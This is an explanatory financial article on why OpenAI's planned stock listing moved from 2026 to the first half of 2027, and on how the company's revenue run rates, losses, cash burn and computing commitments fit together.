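# OpenAI's delayed IPO: why the listing moved from 2026 to 2027, and how the company pays its bills until then

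## What OpenAI planned, and how the date moved

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. In June 2026 it announced that it had begun the paperwork, and it was aiming internally for a sale as early as that autumn. By 1 December, the Financial Times was reporting that the sale was planned for the first half of 2027. OpenAI has never published a target date, so the "delay" is a difference between plans that leaked at different times. Most of what outsiders know about the company's finances also comes from leaks.

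### What a public offering involves

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Until then the company is private, and its founders, staff and a limited number of investors can sell their shares only in private deals. Banks run the offering. They gauge demand from large investors, agree a price with the company and sell the shares to investors. The shares then start trading on a stock exchange, a step called the listing.

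Companies go public mainly to raise money. They never have to repay what investors pay for new shares, though existing owners end up with a smaller percentage of the company. An IPO also lets early investors and employees sell shares that they could not easily sell before, sometimes after holding them for a decade. In return, the company must publish its accounts every quarter, and investors reassess its value every trading day.

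Before a US company can sell shares in an IPO, it has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, in a document called the S-1. Live Bitcoin News says the S-1 usually covers the company's financial statements, business risks, ownership and plans for the money. If the company has always been private, the S-1 is normally where outsiders first see its audited accounts.

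OpenAI filed confidentially, which means it sent the SEC a draft S-1 for staff to review before the public could see it. A confidential S-1 does not commit a company to an IPO, as The Energy Mag noted in *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026). The company must publish the document before it starts marketing the shares, but if it stops before then, its accounts stay private. Until publication, outsiders learn that a draft exists only if the company announces it or somebody leaks it, and they still can't see the revenue, losses, share price or date.

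### Who owns and controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and a nonprofit still controls it. The Energy Mag reported that under a reorganization completed in 2025, the OpenAI Foundation kept control of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, through special governance rights. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The foundation also owns shares and can acquire more if the company meets performance targets, according to Gulf News' *$1 trillion valuation?*. The same article put the stake of Microsoft, the largest corporate backer, at about 27% in late 2025. New shares sold since then will have reduced that percentage unless Microsoft bought enough to maintain it. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, expected its holding to reach about $65 billion by October 2026.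 It led the $122 billion funding round of March 2026 with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and The Paypers named Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among the other investors. Unless OpenAI changes its structure before the IPO, people who buy shares in it will own part of a company that the foundation controls.

### The financial terms, with an invented company

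Reporters describe OpenAI's finances with several measures that sound alike but can differ by billions of dollars. Tern, a small made-up company that sells transcription software by monthly subscription, can illustrate the differences.

Over the past year, Tern delivered $10 million worth of service to its customers. That is its recognised revenue, meaning sales counted under accounting rules for a period that has ended. But Tern was growing, and it brought in $1.2 million in December alone. Multiplying that by twelve gives an annualized run rate of $14.4 million. Run rate is an informal measure with no standard method, so a company can choose which month or quarter to scale up. The result matches a real year's sales only if business holds at that level.

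Tern's running costs for the year were $18 million, which left an operating loss of $8 million. Those costs included $3 million in shares given to staff, which count as an expense but use no cash, so day-to-day business used only $5 million in cash. On the last day of the year, Tern also paid $4 million for servers. Its accountants will spread that cost over the years the servers are in use, but the cash has already gone. Tern's cash burn, the amount by which cash going out exceeded cash coming in before any new funding, was therefore $9 million. In a year with more shares for staff and no server purchases, the burn could have been far smaller than the loss.

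Tern has $18 million in the bank and burns $9 million a year, so its runway is two years. Suppose it has also signed a contract to rent computing power for $6 million a year over the next five years. This $30 million is a compute commitment, which is a promise to pay for chips, data centers or cloud services in future years. It isn't included in last year's loss or burn. Once the payments begin, if nothing else changes, Tern burns $15 million a year and its runway drops to a little over fourteen months.

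So Tern looks for investors. A fund agrees that the company is worth $50 million before the investment, its pre-money valuation, and puts in $10 million. The post-money valuation is then $60 million, and the fund owns a sixth of Tern. If the money is meant to fund Tern until a later event, such as an IPO, the deal is a bridge round.

OpenAI's pre-money and post-money valuations already cause confusion. Quartz (2026) reported a valuation of $730 billion in the company's latest private fundraising, while Cristian Dina of The Next Web wrote in August that investors valued it at $852 billion. Both figures are right, because the first is pre-money and the second is post-money, which includes the $122 billion investment.

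### From late 2026 to 2027

The earliest reports already mentioned 2027. On 29 October 2025 Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that OpenAI was considering filing as soon as the second half of 2026, for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Mulling $1 Trillion IPO as AI Costs Compound* reported that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told some associates the company was aiming to list in 2027, while some advisers thought late 2026 was possible. These details were leaked, and OpenAI said publicly that an IPO was not its focus and that it "could not possibly have set a date", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI May Target $1 Trillion Valuation in IPO, Reuters Says* (2025).

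Over the following months the leaked date moved earlier. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was planning to list in the fourth quarter of 2026 and had started informal talks with banks. Fortune (2026) relayed the report but got no immediate response from the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI secures up to €93bn in record funding deal* (2026), published on 27 February, cited people with knowledge of the plans who said an IPO could come as early as the end of the year. In the most ambitious version, banks and lawyers were working towards September. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, described that plan later in an analyst note. At the time, investingLive (2026), a financial news site, called it "chatter".

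OpenAI's own account begins with a short notice published on its website on 8 June 2026, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently submitted" the document and was announcing it because it expected a leak. It wrote, "We have not decided on timing yet; it may be a while", and added that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company, and that the filing gave it the option of going public sooner. The notice contains no financial figures. It cites Rule 135, an SEC rule that lets a company mention a planned offering without the announcement counting as an offer to sell.

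The announcement also doesn't give the filing date. OpenAI made the filing public on 8 June but had submitted it earlier, though many accounts, including PitchBook's, refer to a "June 8 filing". InvestingLive reported that OpenAI submitted it on 22 May. The company has not confirmed that date, but it is consistent with the word "recently" in the announcement.

On the same Monday the chief executive, Sam Altman, was more specific in private. He told staff on Slack, the workplace chat service, that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", sooner or later in that range. The news site The Information obtained the message, and Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026) summarized it. This is also a leak, though of Altman's own words. A year from 8 June 2026 runs to early June 2027, so a listing in most of the first half of 2027 would still fit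 his forecast.

The New York Times first reported on 25 June, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 to list, in order to hold out for a higher valuation. Until then, the company had been preparing to list as early as the autumn, according to Quartz. Bloomberg reported a day later that OpenAI was weighing a listing as late as 2027, which could put it behind its rival Anthropic. CNBC reported that OpenAI had set no date and had not held the investor meetings that come before an IPO. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) summarises these follow-up reports. The reports described a decision that was still open, so late June is too early a date for the delay itself.

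Friar went further at an all-hands meeting, telling employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) dates the meeting to 19 August. Friar was speaking privately, and CNBC got her words from two people familiar with them, so *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) overstates the case in saying that the remark put the timing "on the record". The report is good evidence of what management was telling staff, and the quotation is specific. But OpenAI had still not publicly ruled out 2026, and a listing that year remained possible under Friar's "sooner", which she tied to the business continuing to grow fast.

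Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO on 11 September, in a recorded interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell. Shontell pressed him on whether the listing would move from 2026 to 2027. "I would say not 2026," he answered, after calling an IPO at that moment ill-advised because of public concern about AI safety. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation that there would be no IPO in 2026, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed a target date.

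Altman ruled out 2026 but did not promise 2027. Fortune's writers interpreted his answer differently. Estrada wrote of an IPO "potentially coming in 2027 or later", while the headline of Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, attributes the 2027 date to Altman. The headline is a reasonable inference, given the question he was asked and what Friar had told staff three weeks earlier.

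In October, press reports spoke of a listing in early 2027. They described the same postponement, not a second one, since Altman had ruled out 2026 a month before. The only new detail was that the listing would come early in the year, and OpenAI had published no timetable to support it.

A second executive, OpenAI's president and co-founder Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal technology conference in Napa, California, on 4 November that he believed the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027. When asked whether it could go public that year, he said yes, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). This is the closest OpenAI has come to naming a year in public, but Brockman did not commit the company to selling shares that year. The same article reports that OpenAI wanted more private money partly in case the 2027 listing was also delayed.

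On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had pushed its listing to the first half of 2027, having initially expected to go public in 2026. The fullest summary, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), attributes the newspaper's account of the fundraising to six people familiar with it, but does not tie the new listing window to any of them in particular. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the same window on the same day and named no source, so it adds little independent support. The window is best treated as a leak reported by one well-sourced newspaper, consistent with what Brockman had said in public four weeks earlier.

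The length of the delay depends on which plan it is measured against. A debut in the first half of 2027 would come roughly four to nine months after the September 2026 listing that some advisers were working towards. It could miss the fourth-quarter plan that the Wall Street Journal reported in January by as little as a few weeks. It would be on time by the 2027 target that Friar was giving associates in October 2025.

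## What OpenAI earns, and why its revenue figures disagree

Until it lists, OpenAI has to cover its costs from sales and private investors' money. Sales grew very fast for most of 2026, reaching about $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $13 billion in all of 2025. Growth then stopped in the autumn, at least by the annualized run rate, the measure OpenAI favours. Run rates are also the main reason outsiders disagree about how much the company earns. Within ten days that autumn, newspapers reported September's run rate first as nearly $70 billion and then as nearly $50 billion.

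### Who pays OpenAI

Most ChatGPT users don't pay. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists the US subscription prices in its profile *OpenAI*: $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus and between $100 and $500 for Pro. Sacra counted more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, and over 9 million paying business users. On 2 December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said on 2 November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months earlier.

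Brockman said in early November that business customers were bringing in more than half of revenue and that the enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. "Enterprise" is a loose label and may include some sales to developers as well as ChatGPT subscriptions. Companies pay $20 to $25 a month for each employee's standard seat, and large organisations negotiate their own price. They can also buy extra credits when staff use more than the plan includes. A customer whose programmers give long tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can therefore owe much more without adding seats.

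Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own software through an interface called the API pay per token, a short chunk of text that the model reads or writes. In Sacra's example, a job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens costs $30 on GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.50 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The same job would have cost $360 at GPT-4's launch price in 2023. Prices have fallen so far that API revenue can grow only if developers' use grows even faster. API sales did rise in the third quarter because of demand for recent models, including image models, according to a report by The Information cited by 金融界.

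OpenAI's newest source of revenue is advertising, which it introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that the ad business had reached a run rate of $1 billion by 31 August, and by early December Friar put it at $3 billion. At that level, ads would make up only about 6% of OpenAI's total run rate.

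### Revenue in completed quarters

The most reliable revenue figure is $13.07 billion for 2025, which Quartz (2026) reported from audited financial documents. The figures for 2026 are all leaks, but they agree well. Sacra gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second. The Wall Street Journal also reported $6.7 billion for the second quarter and called it an 18% rise, which implies just under $5.7 billion for the first.

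The third-quarter figure is the best supported of the three. OpenAI gave its results to investors on a call on 10 November. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the $10 billion total, citing one person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg then reported the same number in a story that ran as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which said revenue was nearly three times its level a year earlier. The Journal later saw documents on the results, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). All of these reports rely on what OpenAI told its investors. They establish that the company gave this figure, but no auditor's opinion on it is public.

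Growth was uneven during 2026. OpenAI missed its internal revenue target for the first quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. Its target for the full year was then $30 billion. The company had also missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Bloomberg credited the third-quarter recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a push into agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole tasks for a customer.

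### How a run rate is built

News reports give at least three accounts of how OpenAI turns recent sales into a yearly figure. Reuters, in a story KSL published as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, described the usual method as multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. The Decoder relayed a report that OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by thirteen. Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), described adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent activity. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

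The choice matters most for customers who pay by use. A subscriber who paid $20 in September will probably pay $20 in October. But a company that spent $1 million on a big coding project in September may spend a tenth of that each month once the project is done, even though a run rate based on September would include $12 million a year from that company.

The $3 billion for advertising is an extreme case. Friar gave the figure at an industry event in early December, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) noted that it followed the spike on Cyber Monday, 30 November. 虎嗅网 reports that the figure is that one day's ad sales scaled up to a year, which means about $8.2 million for the day. Before the holidays, the annualized figure was $2 billion, or about $5.5 million a day. An extra $2.7 million of ads, sold on one of the biggest online shopping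 days of the American year, therefore added $1 billion to annualized revenue. The rise from $1 billion in August to $2 billion before the holidays is better evidence that the business is growing.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

On 29 September Axios reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, and Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026) repeated the figure two days later. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that, according to OpenAI's own investor documents, the run rate was approaching $50 billion at the end of September.

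One explanation is accounting. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The AI developer can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense (gross reporting), or record only its own share as revenue (net reporting). US accounting rules allow either, depending on which company is really selling the service to the customer. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) that Anthropic books such sales gross while OpenAI books certain partner sales net, and that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. Sources for the Financial Times and Reuters gave much the same account.

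The Information's source gave a different explanation, which appears in Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026). Friar had told investors that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September. One unnamed investor applied that growth to the last widely reported run rate, $40 billion, and got $68 billion. But the $40 billion dated from mid-August, when much of the 70% growth had already happened, so the estimate counted that part of the growth twice.

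Starting from the wrong month gives nearly $70 billion with no further assumptions. The accounting explanation requires partners to be selling roughly $20 billion a year of OpenAI's models that OpenAI doesn't count, which is a lot next to a run rate of $50 billion. Converting Anthropic's figure from gross to net would lower it by only 6% to 10%, according to a source in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). That comparison is not decisive, because converting to net removes only the cloud company's cut, while converting to gross can add most of the sale. An investor may have started from the wrong month, and others may have defended the result as a gross figure.

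The reports also disagree about where the number came from. Reuters wrote that OpenAI had indicated nearly $70 billion to investors at a separate event, while CNN's source said the figure did not come from OpenAI.

### Whether the run rates fit together

If OpenAI's run rate grew 70% in three months to reach $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29.4 billion at the end of June. That figure is plausible because second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion equals an average annual rate of $26.8 billion, and the company was growing, so its rate at the end of the quarter would have been above that average.

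The summer figures are harder to reconcile. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* put the run rate above $40 billion and quoted Brockman as saying it had risen more than 20% in July alone. Sacra dates the $40 billion to July. But a 20% rise from $29.4 billion gives only about $35 billion. To reach $40 billion at the end of July after a 20% rise, the run rate would have had to be about $33 billion at the end of June, and Friar's 70% growth would then have brought it to nearly $57 billion in September.

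Mid-August fits much better, because Sacra also reports that the run rate had by then grown 35% since the start of the quarter, and $29.4 billion plus 35% is $39.7 billion. The match may be slightly closer than it should be, since The Information's source said the August figure still included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. Without that money, the August figure would have been somewhat lower.

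Earlier points come from The Standard's *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports*. Together they give this sequence:

| Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | $21.4 billion | Leak, in The Standard |
| End of February 2026 | Just over $25 billion | Leak, in The Standard |
| End of June | About $29 billion | September's figure, with Friar's 70% growth removed |
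| End of July | More than $35 billion | June's figure plus Brockman's 20% |
| Mid-August | About $40 billion | Leak, in Dina; also June's figure plus 35% |
| End of September | About $50 billion | Investor documents, in Dina |
| End of November | About $50 billion | Leak, in Forlini |

Recognised revenue also shows that the $70 billion figure didn't measure revenue as OpenAI counts it. A run rate that climbs steadily from $29.4 billion to $50 billion over three months produces about $9.8 billion of sales, close to the roughly $10 billion OpenAI reported. If the run rate had climbed by 70% to reach $70 billion, the quarter would have brought in nearly $14 billion.

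### The autumn plateau

While negotiating with investors in October, OpenAI told them it expected the run rate to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, mostly through growth in enterprise sales. On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that the run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as at the end of September, and about 20% below internal expectations.

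Those expectations look like the same plan investors had heard. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would reach about $62.6 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that. To still reach $70 billion by the end of the year, OpenAI would have to grow by 40% in December alone.

The Journal's sources at least partly blame GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Some early testers criticized it publicly. 虎嗅网 reports that the investor Matt Shumer found it almost unusable for really complex tasks, and that the developer Theo Browne published a long letter explaining why he hated it. On the day of release, Altman called the model very smart but said OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use and collaborate with.

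Spending data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies, points the same way. In the week to 3 December, GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger version, accounted for an estimated 5.9% of spending there. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had accounted for 23.9% at the same point after its release in September. OpenRouter doesn't cover ChatGPT subscriptions or direct contracts with large companies, so these shares reflect spending by one group of developers rather than OpenAI's total sales.

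But GPT-6.2 can't explain the whole two-month plateau, because it was on sale for only the last two weeks of it. A weak launch can explain why growth didn't resume in late November, but something else must have stopped it in October.

Competition fits those dates better. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it tied with Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.1, on a well-known set of tests and cost 40% as much per task. Nineteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which came close to Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of its API price. That removed most of OpenAI's cost advantage. In its fourth week, Opus 5.5 accounted for a third of all spending on OpenRouter. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's API price, and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. OpenAI had no comparable model to release during this period, because it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in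 late September after the model failed internal safety tests.

Price cuts may also have played a part, although the Journal's sources did not mention them. Benzinga cited an index showing that prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter between mid-July and August. After a cut of that size, customers have to use about a third more to keep revenue level. The Journal's sources said that both consumers and businesses increased their spending by less than OpenAI had hoped.

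OpenAI responded to the report by telling Fortune that advertising was "scaling rapidly", that it was developing cybersecurity products, and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. The doubling is consistent with the other figures. The total grew by 70% between June and September, to $50 billion. If enterprise doubled over that period and made up at least half of the September total, the rest of the company grew by just under 50% at most. But the third quarter ended on 30 September, just as the plateau began, so the doubling doesn't cover the plateau.

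User numbers can't fill that gap either. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by a fifth between early September and early November, and the number of paying users reached 100 million, while the run rate stayed flat. A subscriber on a $20 plan who spends twice as long with ChatGPT pays no more but costs OpenAI more to serve. Brockman seems to have reached the same conclusion. According to 虎嗅网, the day after the 100 million announcement he told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace user numbers as the company's most important measure until the IPO. In practice, this means prioritizing work that brings in money sooner.

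### What the forecasts require

虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's latest forecast is for revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times the 2026 total. That puts 2026 at about $35 billion, which agrees with the report that OpenAI had raised its forecast for that year by about $5 billion from $30 billion.

OpenAI can meet the 2026 forecast without any growth after September. Revenue for the first three quarters comes to $22.4 billion, and a run rate of $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion. If the run rate had instead climbed steadily to $70 billion, revenue for the year would have been over $37 billion. Reaching $35 billion would therefore not be a sign that the plateau is over.

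The plateau matters much more for 2027. If the run rate starts the year at $50 billion and grows at a constant percentage rate to a final level R, the year's revenue is (R − 50) ÷ ln(R ÷ 50), in billions of dollars. For revenue to reach $105 billion, R has to be about $190 billion, which means the run rate would have to grow nearly fourfold in twelve months, or about 12% a month. Growth by a constant dollar amount would need a final run rate of only about $160 billion, but much more of the increase would have to come early in the year.

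OpenAI has grown at close to that pace before, from a much lower base. Its run rate rose about 3.6-fold during 2025, from about $6 billion to $21.4 billion, and 2.3-fold in the eleven months to the end of November 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI before the plateau, points out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. It also raises the possibility that the 2026 surge was a one-off that came when coding agents became good enough to sell widely, and that growth might soon settle down.

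If OpenAI had entered 2027 with the $70 billion in annualized revenue it expected in October, it could have earned $105 billion that year by slightly more than doubling its annualized revenue, to about $150 billion, by year's end. In February 2026, the company was projecting revenue of more than $280 billion for 2030, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). Reaching that from $105 billion in 2027 would require slower growth, about 39% a year.

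## What OpenAI spends, and how fast the cash goes

OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns. In the third quarter of 2026, its costs were about $23.5 billion and its revenue was $10 billion. Most of its spending goes on computing power. The size of its losses depends heavily on the measure. Leaked figures for 2025 range from about $8 billion of cash burn to a net loss of $60 billion.

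### Where $34 billion went in 2025

The best breakdown comes from audited accounts that leaked in June 2026. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published the main lines, and the Financial Times verified them. In billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Microsoft's part of the 2025 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 | |
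| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.5 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | |

OpenAI's 2025 revenue beat its $10 billion target by $3 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Weak sales therefore did not cause the loss.

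OpenAI spent 56% of the money on research and development, which includes the computing used to train and test new models and the pay of the people who build them. Of that, $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, whose cloud service supplied much of the computing. Zitron thinks this was mostly the cost of training. The remaining $8.6 billion has to cover researchers' pay and any computing from other suppliers.

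OpenAI's researchers also use its models heavily. In October 2026 the median researcher's use of AI agents would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices developers pay, 62% more than in September, according to an internal study that 虎嗅网 describes. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000 a day. OpenAI's actual cost is lower, but the chips running these agents can't serve customers at the same time.

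Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells. For OpenAI, that is mainly inference, the computing a trained model needs to answer users' requests. Any share of sales that OpenAI owes Microsoft would probably count as cost of revenue too. Subtracting this cost from revenue leaves the gross margin, which was 43% of revenue in 2025, up from 28% in 2024.

Documents that OpenAI sent its shareholders after the first quarter of 2026 showed a lower gross margin than the audited accounts, rising from 33% to 39%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. The two sets of figures probably don't count the same costs, and free users may explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* (2026) estimates that OpenAI earned $6 billion between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent $4 billion on inference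 for paying and free users together, which leaves a margin of 33%. If the audited accounts book part of the cost of free users under another heading, such as marketing, they would show a higher margin for the same business.

Spending on sales and marketing grew fastest, to five times its 2024 level. The breakdown doesn't list staff pay separately, because accountants divide it among the departments where people work. Part of that pay is in shares. OpenAI gave staff more than $2.3 billion worth of shares in the first quarter of 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier.

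### The losses on paper

Zitron's headline figure, a loss nearly eight times that of 2024, is based on the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.5 billion. The operating loss rose to only 2.4 times its 2024 level. Most of the difference comes from OpenAI's change from a nonprofit structure to a for-profit company.

Before the change, investors held rights that they could convert into shares later. Those rights gained value as OpenAI's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that gain as a loss for the company that issued them. This produced a non-cash charge of $41.55 billion in 2025. With interest and smaller items, the total net loss came to $60.35 billion. The accountants then assigned $21.8 billion of the loss to other owners of the business, which left $38.5 billion for OpenAI itself. That step only divided the loss among owners, though Zitron describes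 it as removing costs.

OpenAI took another charge of the same sort in the first quarter of 2026, when revaluing investors' rights accounted for $12.4 billion of its net loss of over $21.3 billion. Neither charge is a cost of running ChatGPT or brings the company closer to running out of money.

### Losses in 2026, quarter by quarter

The figures for 2026 come from documents and calls for investors, and no audited version is public. They often give an "adjusted" operating loss, which leaves out shares given to staff. In billions of dollars:

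| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Shares given to staff | 2.3 | – | 2.6 |
| Operating loss | 9.3 | – | 13.5 |
| Costs without staff shares | 12.7 | 16.8 | 20.9 |

For the first quarter, The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* gives the adjusted loss as 122% of revenue. That makes $7 billion, and adding the $2.3 billion of staff shares gives exactly the operating loss in the shareholder documents. (Despite the headline, $1.22 was the loss per dollar of revenue, not the cash burn.)

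The two figures reported for OpenAI's third-quarter loss, $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion, are also consistent, because only the larger one includes staff shares. The Wall Street Journal saw documents with an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, or 109% of revenue, as Dina reported in November. The newspaper's sources put staff shares at $2.6 billion, according to 金融界. Adding the two gives $13.5 billion, the operating loss that the Financial Times later reported. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) compares that loss with Anthropic's $567 million.

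OpenAI's loss kept growing in dollars but shrank relative to revenue. Excluding stock compensation, the company lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. The ratio improved because revenue jumped, as costs rose by roughly $4.1 billion in each quarter.

### Why the cash figures differ from the losses

In early December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, citing people familiar with its finances. The fullest summary of that report is by 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The new 2026 forecast is 80% higher than the $25 billion OpenAI expected in February. Over the same months, it raised its revenue forecast by only about $5 billion.

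OpenAI burned $3.7 billion of that total in the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other three, or nearly $14 billion a quarter on average.

OpenAI's cash burn has at different times been lower and higher than its operating loss. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion but burned only about $8 billion in cash. *OpenAI's fast-growing revenues outpaced by massive scale of losses* attributes the gap to non-cash charges, including shares given to staff and Microsoft computing credits, which let OpenAI use Microsoft's cloud without paying cash. Unpaid bills can also reduce cash burn for a while, and OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025.

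That cushion largely disappeared in 2026. The adjusted operating loss for the first three quarters was about $28 billion. If the fourth-quarter loss matches the third's, the year's total will be about $39 billion, $6 billion less than the expected burn. OpenAI must therefore be paying for things that will appear in its accounts as costs only later, as servers do, or it must have fewer credits to draw on. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to large computing contracts and hardware, including a custom AI chip called Jalapeño and a consumer device.

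The operating loss is a better guide than cash burn to whether OpenAI's business pays for itself, because it includes the shares given to staff, which are a real cost to the other shareholders. The $13.5 billion figure therefore matters more to IPO investors deciding what to pay for OpenAI's shares. Cash burn is the better guide to how long OpenAI can wait before it needs new money. Neither measure includes compute commitments.

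### The computing bill through 2030

Early in 2026 OpenAI cut its planned spending on computing from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion through 2030. The two totals may not cover the same years, so the reduction in yearly spending could be smaller than it looks. In July the Wall Street Journal reported a new forecast of $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in Digitimes, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal gave a figure of about $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that this figure covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power, so part of the increase may be a change of definition.

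These plans average $120 billion, $150 billion and $171 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI's revenue will be about $35 billion in 2026, and it forecasts $105 billion for 2027. Even on the smallest plan, an average year of computing would cost more than OpenAI's forecast revenue for 2027.

OpenAI's running costs in the first three quarters of 2026, excluding staff shares, were about $50 billion, and computing was only part of that. So most of the $856 billion for computing and infrastructure comes later, when OpenAI expects much higher sales. 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, reports that the July presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and about $840 billion over the five years. The five-year total is still slightly less than the computing and infrastructure bill.

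The same presentation forecast negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for equipment and buildings, so a negative figure means it is burning cash. Revenue and cash burn together would give OpenAI about $1.12 trillion to spend. If OpenAI paid the whole $856 billion for computing and infrastructure itself, that would use over three-quarters of the total and leave $262 billion for staff, marketing and everything else.

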